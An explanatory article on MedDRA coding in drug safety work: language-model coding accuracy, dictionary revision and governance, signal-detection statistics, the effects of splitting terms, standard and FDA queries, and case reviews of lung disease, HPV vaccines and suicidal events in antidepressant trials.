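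The model was also less reliable at identifying the original words. It put "weakness" and "wiped out" under *Fatigue*, and "wobbly legs" under *Dizziness*. "Wiped out" seems fair, but a patient with weak or wobbly legs may have a muscle or nerve problem without being tired or dizzy.

Xue and colleagues tested a system on a more realistic task in October 2026. The system takes a phrase from a patient's post and retrieves the ten closest matches from about 82,000 lowest level terms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then reads the phrase in context and chooses one of the ten, or none. Human annotators chose independently from the same ten candidates. The model matched the choice the annotators agreed on for 96 of 100 side effects and for 89 of 100 reasons for taking the drug.

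In all 11 errors on reasons for taking the drug, the model picked a candidate when the annotators had decided that none fitted. In five, the right concept was missing from the ten candidates. In the other six, the patient had not named a specific medical concept and had, for example, referred only to health in general. Overall, 13 of the 100 phrases named a concept that none of the candidates expressed. Counting all 13 as errors lowers the accuracy from 89% to 81%.

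This tendency to settle for the nearest term is easy to overlook. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, which used a language model to extract side effects from product labels, cautions that a high mapping rate shows only that the software found some term in the dictionary. That term may be a near match with a different meaning. Software can catch invented MedDRA terms by checking the model's answer against the official list, but a wrong term that is on the list will pass.

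The AskGLP1 system has other weaknesses that its coding score does not reflect. It gives each phrase a single code, even when the phrase names several concepts, so it can repeat the mistake PatientsLikeMe made with nausea and vomiting. Two identical runs disagreed on 3.2% of 1,000 phrases, far below the 12% disagreement between Toneatti's coders, but repeating its own choice on a short phrase is an easier test. The larger losses come earlier, when the model extracts side effects from the posts. On Reddit, it found 78% of the side effects human annotators found.

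Naskar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding*, combined language models with hand-written rules for a research competition on the same problem. Such systems could already save coders much routine work by proposing terms for a person to approve. But reviewers accept some codes that they would not have chosen themselves, so their approval is a weaker check than it sounds. None of the automated systems described here was tested on coding long, ambiguous reports with a free choice from the whole dictionary, the task on which the Norwegian officers did so badly.

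Sometimes no term fits. Many people on weight-loss drugs write about "food noise", meaning constant intrusive thoughts about eating. The AskGLP1 system found no suitable term in MedDRA 29.1, so it left the phrase uncoded and kept the patients' own words. A human coder with the same problem can choose a broader term for now and send the MSSO a change request, a formal proposal to add the missing term.

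## How the dictionary is revised

Suppose a coder at a drug company wants MedDRA to have a term for "food noise". Schroll and colleagues explain that companies may only suggest new terms, or a different place in the hierarchy for existing ones. The coder therefore submits a change request through WebCR, the MSSO's online tool.

According to O'Hare and colleagues, the MSSO's medical officers and an international panel then check whether the proposal follows MedDRA's rules and is complete, medically accurate and in line with internationally accepted standards. If they approve it, staff add the change to the dictionary's files and run quality checks before the next release.

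"Food noise" would probably count as a suitable subject, because MedDRA covers both symptoms and the reasons for taking a medicine. It is less clear whether the phrase names a new concept. If the reviewers decide that it is another way of describing an existing concept, such as a craving for food, they will add it as a lowest level term, and analysts will count it with the cravings. If they decide that constant thoughts about eating are medically distinct, they will create a preferred term with its own row in safety tables. Most readers will see a separate count only if the phrase gets its own preferred term.

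The MSSO's staff and expert working groups also make change requests. Users who notice a wider problem, such as an inconsistency across an area of the dictionary, can send a more general proposal, which the MSSO calls a proactivity request.

Each week the MSSO publishes the changes it has approved for the next version, so subscribers can learn the outcome before the release. Each release comes with an explanation of every decision, including refusals, and users can look up requests back to version 5.1. IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical device regulators, publishes a similar log with its yearly release of device codes.

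### Why requests fail

The MedDRA MSSO guide excludes drug and device names, study design terms, patient details, and anything else that belongs in another field of the record from MedDRA's scope. A request for "nausea in women over 60" should therefore fail. Requests that combine two concepts, or that propose a term for a concept that already has a suitable one, should also fail.

The limits are somewhat flexible. The guide allows adverse event names to include the names of a few common drugs, such as digoxin. It also allows social circumstances, such as bereavement or foreign travel, if they help people evaluate a report. The MSSO can widen the scope further in consultation with its oversight committee, and proposals in the new area then go through the usual review.

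The table compares two releases. ICH published the figures for version 25.1, and the newsletter RegIntelHub reported those for version 29.0.

| | Version 25.1 (September 2022) | Version 29.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of release | Simple | Complex |
| Requests processed | 1,083 | 1,380 |
| Requests approved | 871 (80%) | 1,042 (76%) |
| Other requests | 210 refused, 2 suspended | 338 |
| Changes to the preferred terms in standard queries | 202 | 255 |

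The reviewers clearly scrutinize requests, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones. It also counts a request refused for breaking an obvious rule the same as one refused after a difficult medical judgement.

### March and September releases

The MSSO releases the English version on 1 March and 1 September, and the translations two weeks later. The September release is simple, meaning it can change only preferred terms and lowest level terms. The March release is complex and can change any level of the hierarchy.

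Changes at a high level of the dictionary affect many more reports than changes at a low level. Most users will notice a new lowest level term only when they need it, but merging two high level terms changes every table that uses those groupings, even for companies that had no interest in the request. The MSSO limits such changes to March, so users make these larger adjustments once a year instead of twice.

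### COVID-19

The schedule works badly when a new disease spreads within weeks. Version 23.0, released on 1 March 2020, understandably had no COVID-19 terms, since the WHO had named the disease less than three weeks earlier. But the next regular release was six months away.

At first ICH intended to keep to the schedule. Mezher (2020) reported in *ICH: MedDRA updated with supplemental codes for coronavirus* that ICH announced new terms on 1 April. Users could already see them in the MSSO's online browser, but the terms would not become official until September. Until then, coders were to use existing, more general terms. They would code a test for the new virus as *Viral test*, which could also mean a test for influenza.

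ICH changed course within days. On 10 April, the MSSO and ICH's coding working group issued a special update with the approval of MedDRA's management committee. O'Hare and colleagues date the revised release of version 23.0 to 19 April. The MSSO explained the revision in two webinars that month, which reached more than 1,100 people.

The update added 68 terms and created a new grouping, *Coronavirus infections*, in the class for infections. The MSSO put most of the diagnostic terms in the class for test results, and the terms for treatment and exposure in two other classes. An analyst who searched only the class for infections would therefore have missed many relevant reports.

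A standard query in version 23.1, released in September 2020, solved this problem by collecting the COVID-19 terms from all these classes. The MSSO advised users to apply it to patients' medical histories, test results and reasons for treatment as well as to adverse events. Searching adverse events alone could miss a patient who reacts badly to a COVID-19 drug, because the disease may be recorded only as the reason for taking it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to capture ICSRs for COVID-19 treatments* gives coding that reason as its most important advice.

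The MSSO continued to add terms for three years:

| Version | Release | New COVID-19 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0, special release | April 2020 | 68 |
| 23.1 | September 2020 | 61 |
| 24.0 | March 2021 | 26 |
| 24.1 | September 2021 | 19 |
| 25.0 | March 2022 | more than 50 |
| 25.1 | September 2022 | 11 |
| 26.0 | March 2023 | 8 |

More than 70% of these terms came after the emergency release, which could include only what people knew to ask for in April 2020. Version 24.0, released almost a year later, added terms for the disease's lasting effects and included the results of a review of vaccine terms. The MSSO had started that review in anticipation of the vaccines, but by March 2021 several countries had been vaccinating people for about three months.

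O'Hare and colleagues, who work for the MSSO, write that users received the special release well. They also concede that some national authorities and users were slow to adopt the new terms, because regions differed in their timetables, approval procedures and readiness. During such a delay, two countries can code the same illness differently even though the dictionary has a precise term for it. The MSSO has since expanded its written procedures to cover similar emergencies.

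### What a new version does to old data

A revision can change the figures for old reports even if nobody has edited the reports. A report's groupings follow automatically from its lowest level term, so when the MSSO moves that term to a different group, the report moves too.

Suppose a database receives 100 reports a year under one preferred term, and 30 of them have the same lowest level term. The MSSO then moves that lowest level term to a different preferred term. If the analyst leaves the old reports in the old version, the yearly count falls from 100 to 70, although just as many patients are falling ill in the same way. If the analyst converts the whole database to the new version, the count is 70 in every year, but the counts for earlier years no longer match the tables the company published before the change.

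Converting a database to a new version of the dictionary doesn't apply new terms to old reports. A test coded as *Viral test* in March 2020 keeps that code until someone reads the original words and chooses *SARS-CoV-2 test*. Without that work, a chart of the new term would start abruptly in April 2020, and the older term might decline as coders switched to the new one. An analyst could mistake either for a real change in medical practice.

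Schroll and colleagues report that Toneatti and colleagues compared 436 lowest level terms in versions 5.0 and 6.1 and found that 38 of them (9%) had changed preferred term, System Organ Class or both. Version 6.1 came three releases after 5.0, so an average of about 3% of the terms changed per release.

That was early in MedDRA's history, and the dictionary appears to be much more stable now. The update files for version 25.1 contain 677 records for lowest level terms. The number of these terms grew by 577, so at most about 100 of the roughly 85,000 existing terms changed. The same calculation for preferred terms gives at most 54 changes among some 25,000. A preferred term that moves to another class takes all its lowest level terms with it, but the share of terms affected is still far below 3%.

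The comparison has two weaknesses. Version 25.1 was a simple release, while Toneatti's period included a complex one. Toneatti's terms also came from real trials, and users are probably more likely to request changes to terms they need often. Moving one common term can matter more for a particular drug than moving a hundred rare ones.

Changes to standard queries can also distort trends. If the MSSO adds a preferred term to the query for a condition, the same search of the same database may find more cases the next day. Changes in who reports can distort trends even when the dictionary stays the same. For example, patients and health professionals use different words for interstitial lung disease, so the mix of terms can shift just because more patients have started to report.

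### How users limit the damage

The most important safeguard is storing the verbatim, the reporter's original words. Electronic case reports have free-text fields, including one for a full narrative of the case, according to guidance in the library of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. If the MSSO adds a term for "food noise" next year, an analyst can search the old text for the phrase and recode the matching cases. If a company has kept only the codes, those cases stay mixed in with other reports of appetite or anxiety, and no later version of the dictionary can separate them.

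Rereading every report after each release would be far too much work, so users need to know what has changed. Each release includes a report of the differences from the previous version, and the MSSO has a free tool that compares any two versions. A safety team can use the tool to find the changes that affect its own products and recode only where a new term would make a difference. The weekly lists of approved changes let the team start before the release.

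Organisations that exchange reports also have to switch versions at the same time. In its *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated in 2026), the Danish Medicines Agency says that they should coordinate the exact date. Otherwise a company may send a report with a new code to a regulator whose software does not yet recognise it.

Old versions of MedDRA remain useful after a company switches to a new one. *Safety Central Dictionary Updates*, the release notes for Veeva's safety software, lists 20 supported versions, from 19.1 to 29.0. A company with access to the version used for an old table can reproduce that table exactly, then run the same data in the current version. Because the data are the same, any difference between the two tables comes from the change in the dictionary.

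For version 29.0, RegIntelHub advised companies to plan tests of the upgrade, review the changes to preferred terms and standard queries, and recheck their signal searches afterwards. This work is sensible but laborious, and it has to be repeated every six months. A large company can assign staff to it, but a small research group might reasonably keep one version until its trial ends and accept that its tables will be harder to compare with those coded in newer versions.

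### Who decides and who pays

ICH, which owns MedDRA, chose the MSSO through an open competitive tender. The management committee sets the dictionary's direction and oversees the MSSO's work. More recent documents, such as Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025), call the committee the MedDRA Steering Committee.

The committee includes both regulators and industry. A trade summary from GMP Publishing reports that its new appointments in May 2025 were the Chinese and Saudi regulators and IFPMA, an international federation of drug manufacturers. IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* lists one of the federation's delegates to the committee as a vice president of HUTCHMED, a drug company.

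MedDRA is free for regulators, academics and healthcare providers. Companies pay a subscription that rises with their annual turnover. Mezher (2017), in *Updated: ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines*, reported that ICH had lowered the rates for 2017 and would lower them again for 2018. Just over 5,000 organisations subscribed to MedDRA at that time, and by May 2025 more than 9,000 in 141 countries used it.

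Under this arrangement, a regulator with little money can use the same dictionary as the FDA, and a small company pays less than a large one. The subscriptions also provide a regular income for work that volunteers would struggle to sustain, such as reviewing a thousand or more requests for each release and translating the dictionary. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) reports 14 languages, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports 27.

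Drug companies fund the MSSO, which names the harms of their drugs, so they might influence its decisions. A company could ask it to split a broad term into several narrow ones, leaving only a few cases under each, or to choose a milder name for a reaction. Coders in Study 329 hid suicidal behaviour in these ways, but that affected only one trial, while a change to the dictionary would affect everyone who uses it.

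Several features of the system make this difficult. Companies pay according to their turnover, not per request, so the MSSO loses no fee when it refuses one. A disappointed company can't easily take its business elsewhere, because regulators in the EU, Japan and much of Latin America require MedDRA. The MSSO also explains its decisions to all subscribers, so a regulator or a competitor can object to a suspicious change.

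Still, these are reasons to expect little deliberate distortion, not evidence that none occurs. Comparing companies' requests with those from regulators and academics, along with the MSSO's approval rate for each group, would help test for distortion, but ICH's summary for version 25.1 gives only the totals.

I think the dictionary is more likely to have a less deliberate bias than to be shaped by bought influence, because new terms are added mainly when users request them. Companies employ people who code reports every day and notice when a term is missing. The patients who write about "food noise" have no reason to know that MedDRA exists. Regulators are well placed to request terms for them, since they have free access to the dictionary, receive the patients' own words and have no product to defend.

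## Finding signals in coded reports

Analysts find many signals by looking for disproportionality, which means that an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one medicine than of the reports about others. A new term lets them count "food noise" separately from other complaints about appetite. But the more finely a dictionary divides events, the fewer reports there are under each term, and the harder it is to tell a real excess from chance.

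### The two-by-two table

For each pair of a medicine and an event, the analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four cells:

| | Reports with the event | Reports without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine of interest | a | b |
| All other medicines | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of reports in the two rows:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

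If 1.2% of a drug's reports mention dizziness and 0.4% of the other reports do, the PRR is 3. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

For a rare event the two ratios are almost the same. Both can be high by chance when the counts are small, so analysts also calculate a 95% interval. For the ROR, the ends of the interval are:

ROR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

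The width of the interval depends mostly on a, the number of reports that list both the medicine and the event. This count is usually by far the smallest of the four, so 1/a is the largest of the four fractions.

*A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS) events* (Wu, Ke and Li, 2025) lists common thresholds for a statistical alert. Both the ROR and the PRR require at least three reports. The ROR's interval must also be entirely above 1, and the PRR must be at least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the medicine and the event were unrelated. These thresholds are conventions, and other studies combine them differently. *Is Omalizumab Related to Ear and Labyrinth Disorders?*, for example, requires both ratios to be above 2.

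A third measure, the information component, compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if there were no link between the drug and the event. It is a logarithm to base 2, so 0 means as many reports as expected and 1 means twice as many. Its main advantage is caution with very small numbers. Suppose an analyst expects 0.01 reports of a rare event with a rarely used drug, and one report arrives. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, but that ratio is based on a single patient.

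The Bayesian version of the observed-to-expected ratio stays close to 1, the value if the drug and the event are unrelated, until enough reports accumulate to move it. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In one simple form, the analyst adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count. If the analyst expected 0.01 reports and received one, the ratio falls from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3. If the analyst expected one report and received 100, the ratio falls only from 100 to 100.5 / 1.5, or 67.

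### Why these ratios are not risks

A risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number who took the drug. None of the four cells contains the number who took it, because the database has no record of patients who took the drug and stayed well, or of those who fell ill and did not report it.

The ratios can therefore change even when the risk does not. Suppose 12 of a drug's 1,000 reports are of dizziness, and its PRR for dizziness is 3. A television programme then prompts another 1,000 people to report headaches. Dizziness now makes up 0.6% of the drug's reports instead of 1.2%, so the PRR falls to 1.5, although just as many patients are dizzy.

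The ratios also reflect who takes the drug. Wu and colleagues studied etrasimod, a treatment for ulcerative colitis, and found the highest ROR for ulcerative proctitis, at 152 (interval 49 to 474), based on three reports. Ulcerative proctitis is ulcerative colitis confined to the rectum, so the figure probably reflects the patients' illness much more than the drug's effects.

### How splitting weakens a signal

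Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern one drug. A broad term for some complaint appears in 12 of the drug's reports and in 396 of the others. The dictionary then replaces the broad term with four narrow ones, and both groups of reports divide evenly among them, with one term in each report.

| | a | b | c | d | ROR (95% interval) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
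| One broad term | 12 | 988 | 396 | 98,604 | 3.02 (1.70 to 5.39) | 15.6 |
| Each of four narrow terms | 3 | 997 | 99 | 98,901 | 3.01 (0.95 to 9.50) | 3.9 |

Using narrow terms instead of the broad one hardly changes the ratio but weakens the evidence for it. The broad term passes both sets of thresholds. Each narrow term fails both, because its interval includes 1 and its chi-squared is just below 4. Shrinkage also lowers the estimate more for the narrow terms. The observed count is 2.9 times the expected one in both rows, but adding half a report to each count lowers this to 2.7 for the broad term and 2.3 for each narrow one.

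Every patient is still in the data, and an analyst who combines the reports under all four terms will recover the signal, but it is difficult to know which terms to combine. Coders make this harder when they disagree, because similar cases end up under different terms even when one suitable term exists.

Real trials show the same splitting, as in Brown's 1997 comparison of COSTART with MedDRA. Schroll and colleagues also review a 2004 study in which Fescharek and colleagues recoded a trial from WHO-ART to MedDRA, and the number of terms rose from 214 to 312. In both studies, the average number of events per code fell by about a third. The events also ended up in quite different groups, and both studies concluded that the choice of dictionary can change how safe a drug appears.

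Neither comparison shows that the MedDRA tables were worse. A broad group can hide a rare, dangerous event among common, mild ones. Schroll and colleagues give the example of "gastrointestinal events", which may include both nausea and bleeding ulcers. If a drug causes five bleeding ulcers and the group also contains 300 cases of nausea, the ulcers will barely change the total.

The level of detail can even determine whether an event is counted. Trial tables normally include only events that begin or get worse after treatment starts. Suppose a patient mentions "headache" before the first dose and "head pain" afterwards. An analyst who compares the patient's words will record a new event, while one who compares preferred terms will probably see the same event twice and leave it out. Schroll and colleagues cite a study by Nilsson that identified at least 26 ways to apply this rule. Depending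 on the method, the same test data produced two to seven adverse events.

### Counting at higher levels

The simplest remedy for splitting is to count at a higher level of MedDRA, but the higher levels often group terms badly for this purpose. Große-Michaelis, Proestel and colleagues (2022), in *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*, use abdominal pain as an example. The high level term for gastrointestinal and abdominal pains includes *Oesophageal pain*, which an analyst may not want. It omits *Abdominal discomfort*, which is grouped with *Hiccups* and *Mastication disorder* under a different high level term, so combining the two groups would bring in those terms as well.

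*Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* explains that a high level term in the dictionary groups only terms from its own class. No single high level term can therefore cover a condition such as anaphylactic shock, which affects the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver.

Irrelevant terms add reports to read, and they can also hide a signal. Suppose the high level term in the worked example also contains unrelated complaints that appear in 2% of reports for every drug. The drug's count rises from 12 to 32, and the count for other drugs rises from 396 to 2,376. The ROR falls to 1.34, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.92. Lumping now hides the signal, as splitting did, even though the group contains all the right cases.

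### Standard queries

A standard query avoids the limits of the hierarchy because experts can take its terms from any part of MedDRA. According to CIOMS's *Development and Rational Use of Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs)*, the idea grew out of a meeting at Frankfurt airport in May 2002, which led to working groups of regulators and industry scientists. *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* reports that a query usually contains about 50 to 200 terms.

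Most queries have a narrow and a broad scope. The narrow scope contains terms that very probably represent the condition. The broad scope adds less specific terms, such as symptoms and test results that could have another cause. Große-Michaelis and colleagues report that in MedDRA 24.0 the query for acute renal failure had 19 preferred terms in its narrow scope and 51 in its broad scope, including those 19.

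A broad search misses fewer cases but retrieves more irrelevant reports. It suits a first look at a suspected danger, when missing a case would be worse than reading several unnecessary reports. A narrow search is better for comparing counts between drugs, but even a match in a narrow search doesn't prove that the patient had the condition. The narrow search for acute renal failure includes the term *Dialysis*, which many patients receive for kidney disease that began years before they took the drug.

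Coverage is also limited because experts build the queries by hand. *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms* counted 84 queries in MedDRA version 13 and noted that some safety topics had none. By version 24.1 there were 109, according to *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*. An analyst whose question isn't covered by an existing query must still compile a list of terms.

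### The FDA's custom queries

The FDA has built its own lists of related terms for reviewing trials of new drugs, and released version 4.1 on 29 April 2026. *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs) for Safety Signal Detection*, a presentation by Jeng, an FDA official, illustrates their purpose with a hypothetical drug. Reviewers may see the difference between the drug and the control only when they combine *Anxiety* with terms such as *Nervousness*, *Panic attack* and *Generalised anxiety disorder*.

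These queries also have narrow and broad versions, with written rules for each. A term belongs in the narrow version if it guarantees that the event occurred. *Uraemic pruritus*, for example, is itching caused by kidney failure, so it belongs in the query for itching. The broad version adds terms that reasonably suggest the event, such as *Bronchospasm* in the query for hypersensitivity. The rules exclude terms that are too vague, so the migraine query omits nausea, which often accompanies migraine but has many other causes.

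The FDA's queries sometimes include cases that the standard queries leave out. For example, the FDA's query for pancreatitis includes *Alcoholic pancreatitis* and *Pancreatitis viral*, while the standard query for acute pancreatitis does not. Neither term suggests a drug, but each records only what somebody believed about the cause. If a drug inflames the pancreas, doctors may blame alcohol in some patients who drink, and a query that excluded alcoholic pancreatitis would miss those cases. Including the extra terms in a randomised trial adds noise but little bias, because the control group should have a similar number of cases truly caused by alcohol, but a database of spontaneous reports has no such control group.

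For four conditions, the FDA reduces false alarms by combining terms with other data. A patient meets the definition of drug-induced muscle injury in any of these ways:

- The record has a term from the narrow muscle injury query.
- The urine contains more than the normal amount of myoglobin, a muscle protein.
- The blood level of creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases, is more than five times the upper limit of normal. This does not count if the level was already high before treatment or if the pattern points to the heart.
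- The patient has muscle pain, muscle weakness, and either myoglobin in the urine or abnormally coloured urine, all starting within seven days of each other.

Muscle pain alone is too common to be a useful signal, but the combination is far more specific. This approach needs laboratory results and dates, which trials collect routinely but spontaneous reports often lack.

The queries also need updating. The FDA plans to do this once a year, but Jeng says this depends on the agency's resources. Version 4.0 included terms only up to MedDRA 27.0, so a search with it would miss patients coded only with a newer preferred term. Companies may use the queries but do not have to.

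Software could make new lists of terms faster, though it still needs close supervision. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) describes a system that selects terms close in meaning to the topic. At the setting the study calls optimal, the system's recall was 50% and its precision was 33%. The study recommends starting with a looser setting, which leaves more terms for a person to reject.

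### Interstitial lung disease

Interstitial lung disease shows how much the choice of terms can matter. It is a group of more than 150 conditions that affect lung tissue, often with inflammation or scarring. The symptoms are nonspecific, and doctors often need scans and several specialists to diagnose it. The standard query for the disease has 83 preferred terms, 47 narrow and 36 broad.

For *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*, French researchers searched VigiBase, the WHO programme's database, in March 2024. They found 144,366 reports with at least one of the 83 terms. From the drugs already known to damage the lungs, they then took the five with the most reports and compared their coding. Two of the five, nivolumab and pembrolizumab, are cancer drugs that activate the immune system. The table shows each term's share of each drug's lung codes.

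| Preferred term | Amiodarone | Methotrexate | Everolimus | Nivolumab | Pembrolizumab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interstitial lung disease* | 31% | 36% | 40% | 36% | 34% |
| *Pneumonitis* | 8% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| *Pulmonary fibrosis* | 27% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| *Immune-mediated lung disease* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| All other terms | 34% | 31% | 16% | 13% | 16% |

An analyst who searched only for the obvious term, *Interstitial lung disease*, would have found at most 40% of the codes for any of these drugs. Some of the differences between columns may reflect real differences in the drugs' effects. Amiodarone, for example, may scar the lungs more often than nivolumab does.

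The differences between countries are harder to explain by the drugs. Reports from France and Japan used *Interstitial lung disease* in 55% to 96% of cases, while reports from the United States and Germany used *Pneumonitis* more often. A 2005 study found a similar division under the older WHO-ART dictionary, when France and Japan preferred "interstitial pneumonia" and English-speaking countries more often used plain "pneumonia". Doctors and coders still had different habits after the move to MedDRA, even though they all had the same list of terms.

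These habits can distort comparisons between drugs. Japan supplied 35% of the nivolumab data and 7% of the amiodarone data. If an analyst compares the two drugs using only the term *Interstitial lung disease*, nivolumab will look worse partly because a larger share of its reports comes from Japan, where that term is preferred.

Coding also varies by year. *Immune-mediated lung disease* began to appear in the data in 2019 and 2020, almost exclusively in reports from health professionals. It later reached up to 30% of the lung codes for nivolumab and pembrolizumab. An analyst who followed only the older terms could conclude that these drugs were becoming safer for the lungs. Coding for the three older drugs changed little in more than twenty years.

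The researchers also examined how other scientists deal with these problems. They found 27 published analyses of lung disease in drug safety databases and could read 22 in full. Half of the 22 searched by preferred term, often with *Interstitial lung disease* alone. Four did not clearly describe their search. Only six (27%) ran a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different choices to see whether the result held. None discussed how changes in MedDRA coding over time might have affected their findings.

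Even the unit of counting varied. Of the 15 analyses that specified one, ten counted reports and five counted events. The difference matters most when an analyst combines several terms, because a report that contains both *Pneumonitis* and *Pulmonary fibrosis* counts once in a total of reports and twice in a total of events.

The researchers did not rerun the published analyses, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. A strong effect might well survive any reasonable choice of terms, but a reader cannot tell which results are robust unless someone has tried an alternative. The study recommends that analysts explain their choice of terms and repeat the calculation without countries whose coding differs markedly, without reports from patients, or without cases that involve another lung-damaging drug. One of the 22 analyses, a 2023 study of COVID-19 vaccines, did something similar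 by repeating its narrow search with the broad query. These exclusions also reduce the available data, and removing Japan would discard about a third of the evidence on nivolumab.

### Letting the reports form their own groups

A query works only if somebody already knows which condition to look for. Cluster analysis starts with the reports instead, and groups those that have similar sets of terms, whatever the dictionary calls the condition.

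The Uppsala Monitoring Centre used it to investigate vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. In 2013, three countries raised different concerns. Japan had cases of complex regional pain syndrome, a disorder of lasting, severe pain. Denmark had cases of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. The Netherlands had reports of long-lasting fatigue. The symptoms overlapped, so doctors might have been giving one illness different names or not naming it at all.

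Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, used a program to cluster 39,953 HPV vaccine reports that each had at least two event terms. The program assigned the reports to groups at random and calculated how common each term was in each group. It then moved each report to the group that fit it best, recalculated, and repeated. Because the result can depend on the random start, they ran the program 100 times and kept reports together in the final clusters only if they had landed in the same group in at least 90 runs.

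The four largest clusters contained 71% of the reports and described well-known reactions such as fever, fainting and a sore arm. Four much smaller clusters, with 694 reports between them, instead combined headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting. Between 44% and 89% of the reports in each of these clusters were serious, compared with 24% of HPV vaccine reports overall. Only 15% of the 694 named POTS, complex regional pain syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome, so a search for those diagnoses would have missed about 590 reports. The researchers reviewed the individual cases and judged 77.5% of the 694 relevant to the safety concerns.

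They then calculated a PRR for the combination of symptoms as if it were a single event. Among girls and women aged 9 to 25, the combination appeared in 596 of 45,780 HPV vaccine reports and in 175 of 32,839 reports for other vaccines. The PRR was 2.44, with an interval from 2.07 to 2.89. It was still 2.28 without the reports from Japan and Denmark, where two of the concerns had begun.

The centre's later paper, *Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance* (Norén, Meldau and Chandler, 2021), added shrinkage to the method and tested the new version on three unrelated drugs. Clusters from different runs were very similar, scoring 0.80 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. In a test of whether the clusters made medical sense, assessors spotted a report that did not belong 86% to 94% of the time. But a consistent and medically sensible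 cluster may be unrelated to the drug.

Publicity, for instance, can create a cluster of reports. Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*, applied a similar method to 963 serious Danish reports on HPV vaccines. One of their four clusters had 130 reports, 95% of which arrived after the start of 2015, a period of intense media attention that included a television documentary about vaccinated girls. Ward and colleagues think the coverage probably produced this cluster. Chandler and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by using only reports from before 2015, but the first concerns had become public two years earlier.

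Later studies of whole populations have not supported the suspicion. In *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025) combined studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people. These studies can estimate risk because they include people who stayed well. The risk ratio was 0.99 for POTS, 0.96 for chronic fatigue syndrome and 0.76 for complex regional pain syndrome, where 1 means no difference. They concluded, with moderate certainty, that the vaccine probably does not increase the risk of any of these conditions.

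Chandler and colleagues had already objected that studies of this kind, which count only patients with a specific diagnosis, cannot detect an illness that doctors fail to name. The objection is reasonable, since only 15% of the 694 reports contained a diagnosis. But if the vaccine were causing the illness in many people, some of them should still have been diagnosed, and the rates of diagnosis among vaccinated people should have risen. A very rare effect is harder to exclude, because the interval for POTS runs from 0.46 to 2.22.

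## Expert review of ambiguous cases

Clustering the HPV vaccine reports showed researchers which cases to read, but people had to read them to judge what had happened to the patients. Such a review can involve three separate judgements. If a teenager on an antidepressant swallows twenty tablets, someone has to decide whether it was a suicide attempt, whether the drug contributed, and whether the regulator should act. Each judgement needs different evidence, and different people often make them. A panel may be sure that the patient attempted suicide without knowing whether the drug contributed.

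### What happened: suicidal events in antidepressant trials

In 2003, American and British regulators became concerned that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in children. The FDA decided to pool the results of 24 placebo-controlled trials, but it could not trust the labels on the events. It had already come across "emotional lability", the term that concealed suicidal behaviour in Study 329. In another trial, the label "suicide attempt" had been given to a patient who slapped herself in the face. Such labels could hide or exaggerate harm, so the pooled figures could have been too low or too high.

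The FDA therefore commissioned researchers at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute to classify every event that might have been suicidal. They wrote a set of rules called the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), which has eight categories:

| Group | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | Completed suicide | Death from self-injury with some intent to die |
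| Suicidal | Suicide attempt | Potentially self-injurious act with at least some intent to die |
| Suicidal | Preparatory act | Steps towards an attempt that stopped before any harm could begin |
| Suicidal | Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of suicide or of wanting to be dead, without such steps |
| Indeterminate | Self-injury, intent unknown | Deliberate injury for an unclear reason |
| Indeterminate | Not enough information | Reason to suspect suicidality, but too little detail to classify it |
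| Not suicidal | Self-injury without suicidal intent | For example, cutting to relieve distress |
| Not suicidal | Other | An accident, or another medical or psychiatric event |

MedDRA coders must not infer that a patient wanted to die, but the Columbia raters could do so under written rules. Some acts alone were enough to infer intent, such as a gunshot to the head or, in one of the trials, self-immolation. Otherwise a rater needed two pieces of evidence, such as the number of pills taken, a previous attempt or the place of the injury. Cuts on the legs, for instance, are usually evidence against an intent to die.

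The drug companies first searched the records of 25 trials, which included 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17, for fragments such as "overdos", "hang" and "slash", and found 114 possibly suicidal events. The researchers then widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427. This let them find cases the companies had missed, and it meant that raters could not assume every case was suicidal.

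The companies wrote a narrative of each event from the trial records. The FDA then removed the names of the drug and the company, the patient's diagnosis and the treatment group. It also removed mentions of any other medicines, because a drug for a known side effect could reveal which antidepressant the patient was taking. The Columbia researchers deleted the original labels, including whether anyone had called the event serious.

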